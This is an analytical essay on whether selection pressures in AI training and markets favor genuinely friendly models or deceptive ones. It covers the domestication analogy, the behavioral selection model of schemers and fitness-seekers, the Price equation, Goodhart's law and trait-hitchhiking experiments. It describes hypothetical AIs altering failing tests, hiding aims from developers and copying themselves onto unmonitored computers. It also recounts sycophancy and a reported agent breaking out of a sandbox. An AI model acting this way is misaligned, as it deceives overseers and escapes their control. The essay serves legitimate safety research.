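Boudry sets a higher standard for a Darwinian account of deception, requiring that deceptive agents pass on the trait and outcompete honest ones over many generations. In practice, though, companies retrain models that behave deceptively and, by one account Boudry cites, are racing toward better alignment. HH lasted only days, so it does not meet that standard, but it does show that the first step can happen under full human control.

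Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out what its selectors want and hides its selfish aims from them. They object that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how AIs become selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the AI would be just as dangerous if its selfish aims came from somewhere else. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as a different problem from natural selection. Their objection also does not apply to functional deception, which needs no hidden aims, as in the case of the hornet moth.

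### Many selectors and more intelligent AIs

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants of a model with publicly available weights spread. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that most domestication had no central control either. Thousands of people with their own preferences bred medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan. If selectors want different things, their AIs should develop in different directions, so it is less likely that all the AIs will become selfish.

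Boudry is right that selection by many different people is still human selection. But people with different aims can share the same weakness. One user may want a tutor and another a programmer, and both may prefer the version that praises their work. Variety among selectors also gives little protection if a single careless or malicious breeder can release an AI that spreads by itself.

The best-known objection is that selection for intelligence, unlike selection for milk yield, may weaken human control. Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

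This is good evidence that ability does not create a motive. It is weaker evidence that control will remain easy, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and getting better at chess does not teach it to do anything else. Companies, however, want AI agents that can write code, use the internet and get around obstacles. A commenter on Boudry's later essay raised a more relevant case, in which an agent system running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An agent might do this without any desire for power, if breaking in helped it finish its task.

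### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent a shorter version of these arguments to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it as *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues replied on July 2, 2026. Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and Boudry supports the Müller group's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close the danger is and how much evidence governments should need before they act.

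Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome experts consider possible, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

Boudry answers that precaution can also harm people. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution killed tens of thousands of people. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, and neither side's position bears on which traits selection favors.

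There is disagreement about phenotypic evaluation, which means judging AIs by their observable traits. Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to rely on it and that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders always worked this way, shaping dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already noted that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

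Breeders have usually been able to get the traits they look for without understanding how those traits arise, but this history is less reassuring about rare failures. One vicious dog in an otherwise gentle breed can bite only the people near it, and its owner can then prevent it from breeding. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so all of them share any fault, even one that appears only in unusual circumstances. An AI may also be better than a dog at recognizing when someone is testing it.

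Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Darwin was explaining why natural selection is so much more powerful than a breeder. The same contrast means that guided selection may not change traits the breeder cannot see.

### Variants bred to please

Müller and colleagues also argue that even if a company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and hostile users may select for skill at attacking others. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm but blames the people involved. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and we can explain the result without calling the cigarettes selfish. Similarly, breeding an AI for a harmful purpose is human misuse rather than blind evolution.

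That reply counts against the claim that markets turn AIs into wild animals. It does not settle whether human choice favors genuine or apparent friendliness, because a domesticated variant can also mislead people. Not every such case involves misuse. OpenAI did not set out to sell flattery when it released HH, and the users who preferred HH were not trying to harm themselves. Both had ordinary reasons for their choices, and together they selected a variant that told people what they wanted to hear.

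Boudry cites sycophancy as evidence of domestication, writing that the pressure for obedient and helpful AIs has made them annoyingly sycophantic. If so, the pressure that makes AIs docile also makes some of them less honest. Sycophancy is more harmful in an AI than in a dog because people rely on an AI's answers when they make decisions about their health or money.

Drexler makes the same comparison with domestic animals, but mainly worries that selection for pleasing people will make AIs extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of their judgment and values. Companies have already optimized social media algorithms for engagement, and the algorithms worked as intended while contributing to addiction and polarization.

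The people who choose among AI variants can also have different interests from the people who use them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes tamed AIs as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine." A company that earns more when people spend longer with its assistant may prefer a variant that keeps users talking, even if a shorter and franker answer would serve them better.

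Control over reproduction still matters in such cases because it lets people remove a bad variant once they recognize it. OpenAI withdrew HH after users complained, but subtler flattery might have drawn no complaints.

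## The case that selection cannot tell friendly motives from others that behave alike

Hendrycks, like Boudry and Friederich, tries to predict what AIs will be like from who or what selects them. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argued that knowing the selector is often not enough, because very different motives can lead to the same actions. Their *behavioral selection model* predicts that both friendly and dangerous motives could survive training.

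### From behavior to influence

The cognitive patterns that compete for influence in the model can be very simple. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for trash whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. If picking up trash earns a reward, training strengthens that pattern, and the robot reaches for trash more often. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's behavior, which researchers could estimate by switching the pattern off.

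Some patterns are *motivations*, meaning that they incline an AI toward whichever actions it predicts will bring about a certain result, even one as modest as closing every bracket in a program. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to describe how an AI acts, not what it feels or how its network represents a goal.

They then draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent, the arrows run from a pattern to the agent's actions, then to its test results and reward-model score, and then to the reward. A higher reward leads the training program to strengthen the pattern, so the pattern has more influence after release. The last arrows run from that influence to its effects, such as long-term power.

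One can predict how well a motive will do by finding its goal on the diagram and checking whether pursuing that goal would also increase the motive's influence. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible. A *fitness-seeker*'s goal is influence after release, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. A *schemer*'s goal is something that influence would help it get later. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when programming and flattering people in conversation, that together earn the highest reward.

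Selection favors the pursuit of other goals only some of the time. An agent that wants a high number in the training log will write good programs as long as that is the best way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log directly, the number goes up but training doesn't strengthen the motive.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a simple version of the central claim for an agent that must weigh a task against a second objective. In a sandbox where only doing the task gets copied, selection favors the policy of always doing the task, whatever objectives the agent's builders gave it.

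### Three AIs with the same score

Suppose a company trains three AIs to write programs and scores them on 1,000 sound tests. The first AI wants the customer's program to work. The second wants a high score. The third wants to control as many computers as possible in the long run, and expects to control more of them if the company releases it. All three have good reason to write correct programs, and each passes 990 tests. The training program uses only the scores, so it treats all three alike.

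The company then puts the three AIs to work. A customer's payroll program fails a test, and the quickest way to make it pass is to alter the test. The friendly AI tells the customer about the problem. If the score-seeker still acts as though someone were grading it, it alters the test. The schemer also tells the customer, because it would lose its position if it were caught altering the test. Months later, each AI gets access to a group of computers that nobody monitors. The friendly AI and the score-seeker use them for the job, but the schemer also installs a copy of itself on them.

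A developer who compared the three after the payroll incident would keep the friendly AI and the schemer. Those two behave differently only on the unmonitored computers, and the schemer already has what it wanted by the time the difference appears.

Boudry and Friederich object that deception cannot explain where selfish aims come from. That objection does not affect this model, because the schemer's goal might come from the training text or an accident of training. Selection on behavior will not remove the goal as long as the schemer behaves well.

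### What breaks the tie

When two motives earn the same reward, selection does not change how likely they are relative to each other. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a belief on evidence. If a friendly motive starts out twice as likely as a reward-seeking one, and both would produce the behavior that training favors, the friendly motive remains twice as likely. They use the term "implicit prior" for everything, other than selection on behavior, that makes one motive more likely than another.

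When the reward is flawed, the friendly motive no longer ties with the others and usually scores lower. Suppose 2 percent of the tests contain mistakes, so an AI that writes what the customer wants scores 98, while one that also satisfies the faulty tests scores 100. If each round of training multiplied a motive's strength by its score, a friendly motive that began twice as strong as reward-seeking would be about a quarter as strong as reward-seeking after a hundred rounds. A schemer would gain as much as the reward-seeker, because it would satisfy the faulty tests too.

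Developers can reduce this disadvantage through *inoculation prompting*, instructing a model during training to exploit such mistakes. An obedient AI then also earns full marks, and the developers can check whether it still cheats without the instruction. Training on faulty tests might also change an AI's beliefs without changing its motives. An AI that loses points for ignoring a faulty test may conclude that its developers wanted the faulty answer. It would still be trying to help, and the developers might be able to correct it by explaining the mistake.

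The starting point matters too, because training can strengthen only what an AI tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, and so stay closer to what they learned from human writing. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration likewise determines which motives training can reward or penalize.

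*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a behavior spreads under a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several responses to the same prompt:

rate of change in log-odds ≈ *k* × *g* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of responses that show the behavior, and the log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The advantage *g* is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and *k* is a constant that depends on the training method. If two behaviors have the same advantage, but one appears in half of all responses and the other in one in a thousand, the share of the first grows about 250 times as fast. After fitting *k* to one training run, the Beam developers found a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

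That is good evidence that early frequency and reward together largely predict which behaviors will spread, but it doesn't show which motives will. If two motives produce the same behavior, *g* is zero between them, and the formula gives no reason to expect either to replace the other.

The motives that are more likely before selection begins may therefore prevail, and developers have some control over which those are. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects what follows, including a "rich-get-richer" effect. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that friendly motives could start with a high prior probability if developers make the intended character very salient to the model, for example through a written specification.

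Other parts of the prior favor less welcome motives. One general goal may take up less of a network than hundreds of separate habits, which would make both fitness-seekers and schemers more likely relative to kludges. Schemers may also be more likely because almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek influence, so many different goals could produce them. One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, since models learn arithmetic even though there are far more ways to get a sum wrong than right.

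Speed, however, counts against the schemer, which has to work out that a high score serves its plan. A reward-seeker can go straight for the score, and a habit needs no planning at all. If developers penalize long answers, the schemer's extra reasoning can lower its reward. Even without a penalty, the extra reasoning may matter, because a network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each word.

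### Why training may favor fitness-seekers over schemers

Mallen develops the comparison in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should pursue reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. During training it always does, so the part of the reasoning that would make the schemer stop is never used. Training does nothing to maintain computation that never affects the reward, so this part may fade, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake.

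The argument is plausible but limited. Unused reasoning might fade too slowly to matter, and a schemer that occasionally found a chance to act on its plan would keep using that reasoning. Mallen also notes that developers select again when they test a finished model. This second selection favors AIs that care about more than their training reward, which include both schemers and some fitness-seekers.

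Fitness-seekers differ in what they want. The standard reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A narrower kind wants only a high *return* on its current action, the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. With one reward at the end of the episode and no discount, every action has the same return, so the two kinds behave alike. The narrower kind might still be safer, because it is hard to seize power in a single action and because each action would have less reason to cooperate with the others. An *influence-seeker* wants to be the AI that does the work after release, and will give up reward to stay in place.

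Developers have a reasonable chance of detecting the standard reward-seeker. In an "honest test", they give an AI real control over its reward inside an isolated system and tell it the truth about what they are doing. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then retrain or discard it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, as a friendly AI would. But the test works only if the AI believes what the developers tell it, and an AI has reason to suspect that they will interrupt as soon as it misbehaves.

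Reward-seekers may also be safer monitors than schemers. A reward-seeker checking the work of a copy of itself can earn reward by reporting misconduct and gains nothing by covering it up, while a schemer might protect a copy that shares its goal. This advantage disappears once attacks are too subtle for developers to confirm a report, because the reward-seeker would no longer expect a reward for making one.

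Powerful fitness-seekers could still be dangerous. If an AI regards its whole period of service as one long episode, taking control of the reward system could be the best way to score well. Influence-seekers usually care about a shorter period than schemers do, but they might still seize power if they could, since nobody can remove an AI with total control.

Mallen worries most about what developers do after they find a problem. If they keep training a visible reward-seeker until it passes the honest test, it may learn to distrust the test, or they may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer. This resembles the antibiotic argument of Müller and colleagues, except that here selection may replace a detectable motive with a less detectable one. Mallen thinks developers who were not racing each other could avoid this fairly easily by keeping some of their best checks out of training and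 using them only to judge the result. In a race, a company whose models keep failing those checks must choose between releasing an AI it knows is misaligned, training away the warning signs, and losing.

Even if selection cannot detect motives, competition makes deception more likely because it pushes developers to rely on weaker evidence. Friendly and scheming AIs that behave alike are indistinguishable only to developers who judge by behavior. If developers could reliably read an AI's computations, they could select for a friendly pattern directly, and a schemer might be unable to control how its thoughts looked at that level. Scoring each step of the work instead of the outcome would not have the same effect, since a schemer can behave well at every step.

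### Varied training and general motives

Mallen and Shlegeris argue informally that a single motive that works everywhere might beat a kludge. Each time an AI meets an unfamiliar task, its old habits may fail while the thought "what would score well here?" still helps. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It sorts an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to that task, and writes the average reward as

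average reward = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

where *p* is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, *s* is the average reward those attempts earn and *l* is the average for the rest. If *s* is greater than *l*, reward-seeking becomes more common. But *s* and *l* also change during training, because an approach improves with practice and the more common approach gets more of it. Reward-seeking usually starts out very rare, so local skill may catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

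On a single type of task, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and skill specific to that task catches up slowly, or if it starts even and improves much faster.

Task variety changes the outcome if practice at reward-seeking carries over between tasks and practice at local skills does not. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 attempts and reasons about reward in 1 percent of them. If every attempt is at the same task, it practices the local skill 99,000 times and reward-seeking 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it practices each local skill only 990 times but still practices reward-seeking 1,000 times.

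The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over. In the model, each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the required number of tasks by roughly the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, some more alike than others, gave a similar pattern.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that an attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, that the benefits of practice on different tasks simply add up, and that the AI trains on all the tasks at once. They also assume that getting better at a task with reward-seeking does not help the AI do it without reward-seeking, or the reverse. *Physics of RL* concedes that this last assumption is probably unrealistic. For example, a programmer who learns to find bugs can use that skill whether the aim is to please a customer or a grader.

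Other skills besides reward-seeking also carry over between tasks. One commenter gave the example of arithmetic. Working out what the customer wants is another, and it comes naturally to a friendly AI. Where the reward matches what people want, a variety of tasks should favor a friendly disposition over narrow habits about as much as it favors reward-seeking. Variety helps reward-seeking in particular when many tasks have flawed rewards, because an AI that thinks about the grader can exploit flaws it has never seen before.

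The model is mainly useful for suggesting experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested for reward-seeking at four stages of training OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same effect in the open model Olmo 3.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a more general framework, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research call Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training setups and models. They want measurements to settle disputes that have so far rested on qualitative arguments, and they hope developers who know which pressure produces a harmful trait will be able to remove the cause. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows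 traits through training with the Price equation.

Such measurements are easiest for traits that researchers can recognize in an AI's responses, such as flattery or open reasoning about the grader. Scheming is harder to count because a scheming AI can behave like a friendly one, which is also why selection may miss it.

### What the model leaves out

Oliver Habryka, a commenter on the original essay, objected that the model ignores reflection, and Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the most important influence on AI motives. People's motives come partly from evolution but also from culture and from thinking about what they value. An AI that thought about its goals at length might likewise end up with goals that training never selected.

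Reflection could undo the advantage that training gives to fitness-seekers. An AI that mostly wants reward now, but also has a weak long-term goal, may drift toward the long-term goal as it thinks, because that goal gives it a reason to preserve the goal, while wanting reward now gives it no reason to keep wanting reward later. Mallen adds that "reward" may stop being a useful idea for an AI with options far beyond anything in its training. Reflection could also favor friendliness, if an AI with mixed motives came to endorse the better ones.

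The order of events in training may also matter. An AI that loses points for a crude form of cheating early on may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. Its final motives then depend on what it happened to try first, which a single diagram of causes and effects does not capture. If advanced AIs one day design their successors in detail, selection on behavior may explain even less about the successors' motives.

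Another critic questioned whether the three categories matter, since an AI in any of them could behave well or badly after release. The critic thought researchers should look for AIs that act the same way in training and in use. Mallen replied that schemers are much more dangerous, because a fitness-seeker will probably keep behaving much as it did in training and its unwanted aims are likely to be more limited. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, also wants researchers to distinguish actions from motives when they predict the effects of a change in training. Testing for consistency is useful, but no finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a schemer might act differently.

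The model is also hard to apply to continual learning. It is about which motives will have influence after training, but an AI that keeps learning from its users never finishes training. Mallen and Shlegeris reply that one can choose a particular moment and ask what would give a motive influence then. This fixes the definition but makes prediction harder, because every conversation before that moment may have changed the AI.

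Selection can act on the notes that copies of an AI share, as well as on its weights. Notes that lead later copies to preserve and repeat them will spread, even if the developer never rewarded what they contain. Mallen and Shlegeris think a similar process helps explain why Grok, xAI's chatbot, took on a persona called MechaHitler in 2025.

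## When choosing the friendliest-looking variant yields a friendlier one

The three positions disagree on four points. Boudry and Friederich's optimism depends on a variant's test score predicting how it behaves when untested, which Mallen and Shlegeris doubt. Hendrycks's pessimism depends on friendliness being easy to fake without being detected. The other two points are how the population is structured, because cooperators do better when they deal mostly with one another, and what developers, buyers and users reward. Settling those two requires experiment and observation, but simple arithmetic can clarify much about test scores and how easy faking is.

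### The Price equation

George Price published the Price equation in 1970. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it from a few definitions.

Suppose each variant *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all the AI in use and has some measurable trait *z*ᵢ, such as the percentage of questions it answers honestly. After a round of selection, its share is *p*ᵢ′. Its fitness is the ratio of the two:

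*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ′ / *p*ᵢ

A variant whose share doubles has a fitness of 2. Because the shares always add up to 1, average fitness, weighted by share, is always 1. A variant's successors may also differ from it by some amount Δ*z*ᵢ, for instance because the developer trained them further. The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

change in average *z* = Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

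The terms without Δ*z*ᵢ amount to the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *z*. Since average fitness is 1, that difference is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to gain share, and negative if they tend to lose it. The result is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

where E means the average over the original population. The covariance is the selection term. What remains is the transmission term, which measures how far successors differ from their predecessors and gives more weight to the variants that grew.

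For example, two assistants might each have half the market. One answers honestly 60 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, so the average is 70 percent. Users prefer the less honest one, and its share rises to 75 percent. Its fitness is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.5, so selection lowers average honesty by 5 points. Meanwhile, the less honest assistant's maker raises that assistant's honesty by 4 points. Because the assistant now has three quarters of the market, transmission adds 3 points to the average. Average honesty falls by 2 points, to 68 percent, even though neither assistant became less honest.

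Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore doesn't change the trait's average if all variants are alike in the trait, or if the trait has no linear association with fitness. The slope is zero when friendly AIs and schemers get the same scores and nothing else affects which ones developers keep.

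The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population and cannot by itself forecast anything. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to footballers who say they will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner's reply is that someone who is still learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both points apply here. The equation can't settle whether selection favors friendly AI, but it identifies what one would have to measure, which is how fitness varies with genuine friendliness and not with test scores. (Theorists can also split the covariance into one part for competition between groups and another for competition within them.)

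*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also points out that the covariance may be different in the next generation, so a measurement made today may not hold later. For example, users who have had a bad experience with a flattering assistant might start to avoid flattery.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, do obtain a forecast, because they specify how selection works. They consider training that maximizes a reward *r* but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior, with a penalty of strength λ. If training finds the best possible balance, the gain on any other measure *m* is

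gain in *m* = Cov(*m*, *e*^(*r*/λ) / E[*e*^(*r*/λ)])

The fraction acts as fitness because training multiplies how common a response is by that amount. Everything on the right comes from the original model, so a developer could sample responses, rate them for reward and honesty, and estimate in advance whether training on the reward would raise or lower honesty. In tests on summaries and on safety, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward. But real training may not reach the optimum. Two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short of it, while generating many responses and keeping the best one came close. The estimate also requires someone who can tell which responses are honest.

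### Traits that change without being rewarded

Darwin warned that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal too, because of "the mysterious laws of correlation". Biologists now call this a correlated response to selection. *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* gives an example from fish farming, where selecting for growth alone also changed how much feed the fish needed per unit of growth. The change was larger when the genetic correlation between the two traits was stronger. Similarly, Soviet geneticists who bred foxes only for tameness also produced foxes with floppy ears.

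The standard formula adds up the direct and indirect effects. For two traits it is

change in trait 1 = *G*₁₁*β*₁ + *G*₁₂*β*₂

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the strengths of selection on each trait, *G*₁₁ is the inherited variance of trait 1, and *G*₁₂ is the inherited covariance of the two. If nobody selects for trait 1, *β*₁ is zero, but the trait still changes if *G*₁₂ and *β*₂ are both nonzero. The two terms, *G*₁₁*β*₁ and *G*₁₂*β*₂, can also have opposite signs. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of wild red deer, suggests that neglecting correlated traits may partly explain why predictions of evolution in nature often fail.

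*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* looked for the same effect in language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four possible answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In five versions of the experiment, the prompt included a hint, in which a user suggested one of the answers. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The researchers trained three models in each version, for 100 updates each. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight responses to each question.

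They then tested all the models on 512 other questions. They asked each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint recommended it. A model that ignored hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, ended up ignoring hints. This is because guessing among four answers earns the reward a quarter of the time, while copying a hint that is right half the time earns it twice as often. At 25 percent, copying is no better than guessing, and at 10 percent it is worse.

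The reward contained no mistake, since it was never given for a wrong answer. But a developer who tested the models only on questions whose hints were mostly correct would have overestimated their arithmetic ability, and might not have noticed that they would agree with a user who was wrong. Including enough wrong hints in training was also a simple remedy, but a developer has to think of the problem to apply it.

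Copying a hint helped the models in this experiment earn reward, so the trait is not quite like the foxes' floppy ears. A simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking* isolates correlation better, using 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each and a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when good responses happened to have it more often than bad ones, and less common when the reverse was true.

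The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. By the end of training, its estimate of the increase in hint-following was within 0.033 of the measured change in every version, on a scale where 1 is complete copying. A further experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on math word problems and tracked features of its internal computations. The estimated and measured changes in these features had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 would be perfect agreement in size.

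The researchers calculated a response's fitness by comparing its probability before and after each update. Because this requires the updated model, the equation does not make predictions in the usual sense, and they call it an "accounting mechanism". It is useful because it separates the effects of selection and transmission. When training could alter the layers in which the researchers measured the features, one feature became weaker overall during the first three updates. Selection had strengthened it by about 0.10, but transmission had weakened it by about 0.15 because the same responses now activated it less. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the reward worked against the feature.

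### Picking the best of a hundred

The danger in choosing by appearance depends on how much appearances vary and on whether they go together with real friendliness. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A company makes 100 variants and gives each a friendliness score, which is the sum of two parts:

score = *g* + *a*

The genuine part, *g*, reflects how the variant treats people whether or not anyone checks. The appearance-only part, *a*, comes from things like a warm tone, flattery or a knack for recognizing tests. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The company releases the variant with the highest score, and the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The expected rise in *g* is

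rise in *g* = 2.5 × Cov(*g*, score) / SD(score)

where SD is the standard deviation. Cov(*g*, score) is the variance of *g* plus its covariance with *a*. The rise in *a* follows from the same formula with *a* in place of *g*.

| Variance of *g* | Variance of *a* | Correlation of *g* and *a* | Change in *g* | Change in *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +1.1 | +4.5 |
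| 1 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +4.4 |

In the top row, the company gets a much friendlier AI, although half of the winner's score comes from appearance alone. In the middle row, appearances vary more and the winner scores higher, 5.6 instead of 3.5, but is less friendly than the top row's winner. It is still a good deal friendlier than average. So a test that mostly measures appearance can be useful, as long as appearance is unrelated to actual friendliness.

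In the bottom row, the company would do better to pick a variant at random. Such a negative correlation could arise if flattery raises the score while honest criticism lowers it, making the frankest variants look the least friendly. With these variances, choosing the highest score lowers expected *g* only if the correlation is below −0.5. If *g* varies at least as much as *a*, choosing the highest score can't lower expected *g*, whatever the correlation.

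Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit as the selector demands higher scores. The score becomes a poor guide to differences among the very best candidates, but they call this case "benign" because selection still increases the goal.

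The bell curve is an important assumption because it makes extreme values of *a* very rare. Suppose instead that one variant in 1,000 finds a flaw in the test worth 50 points, and that the other numbers are the same as in the top row. With 100 variants, the chance that any has found the flaw is only 10 percent, and the expected rise in *g* is about 1.6. With 1,000 variants, the chance is 63 percent. A variant that has found the flaw will win whether or not it is friendly, so the expected rise in *g* drops to about 1.0.

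Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, and stronger selection drives the goal toward its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that the score can become negatively correlated with the goal when extreme errors are common enough. A benign situation may also become harmful during training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high reward accompanies real quality early in training, but superficial features come to dominate the score once the model produces responses unlike those the reward was based on.

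### Making the score more informative

A company that wants *g* to count for more can try to reduce the variation in *a*, for example by averaging several judges. In the middle row of the table, four judges with independent errors would reduce the variance of *a* from 4 to 1, and the rise in *g* would return to 1.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a model trains on the average of *n* reward models, its shortfall from ideal training shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

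The proof assumes that the judges' errors cancel out on average. If all the judges like flattery, adding more of them won't remove that bias. Suppose half of the variance of 4 comes from tastes the judges share. Even with infinitely many judges, the variance of *a* would still be 2, and *g* would rise by only about 1.4. This is a serious limitation for user ratings, because even millions of users have many tastes in common.

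Another way is to check the winner with a different kind of test. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes that developers judge an AI by standards they did not use in training, as well as on new examples of the old ones. Its example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers, which may get better at predicting ordinary driving, and so score higher on new examples of the same test, while reacting less safely to rare hazards. In the middle row of the table, the winner's score of 5.6 would fall to about 1.1 on a new test that measured *g* with errors unrelated to those of the first. The drop would show the company how much of the original score was appearance. The new test would reveal much less if *a* came from a general ability to recognize tests, since that ability would raise the new score too.

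Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection over many generations. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had one score for how well it did on an alignment test and another for how much good it did in the world. Models with higher test scores left more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does well on the test but is harmful, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

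When test scores and real value were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected value of about 25 percent before selection to an average of 35 percent after it. No beliefs were deceptive when the correlation was perfect. The final share stayed between 19 and 21 percent whether the simulation favored high scorers slightly or heavily. Those populations had no mutation, so stronger selection could only sort the original models faster.

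A version with three clusters of beliefs had a more worrying result. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, 32 percent were deceptive at the end. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because the final figure can include harmful beliefs from the other clusters.

Eicher also compared remedies. Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on their own, and slightly reduced the models' real value. Evaluators who became better at recognizing real value reduced deception, though the models' test scores fell. The best results came from combining both with mutation, which supplied new beliefs for the better tests to select. The simulation is very abstract, and its beliefs do not interact, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about real AI. The direction is plausible, however, because new questions are of little use to an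 evaluator who cannot judge the answers.

### Good scores with bad conduct elsewhere

In the examples so far, *g* contributes to the score. A test might also reward conduct that is linked to entirely different conduct outside it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model with such a link. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. At first the model played each character about half the time.

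The researchers then rewarded correct answers to the A questions only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. Accuracy on the B questions, which were identical except for the label, fell from 40 percent to zero. The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, but training had selected Alice, who refused them.

Testing on newer material did not solve the problem. In another version, the questions were labeled by year, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions improved the answers for that year, and training on 2026 questions then did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept correcting the latest failure would see progress each time but still face an unexpected failure the following year.

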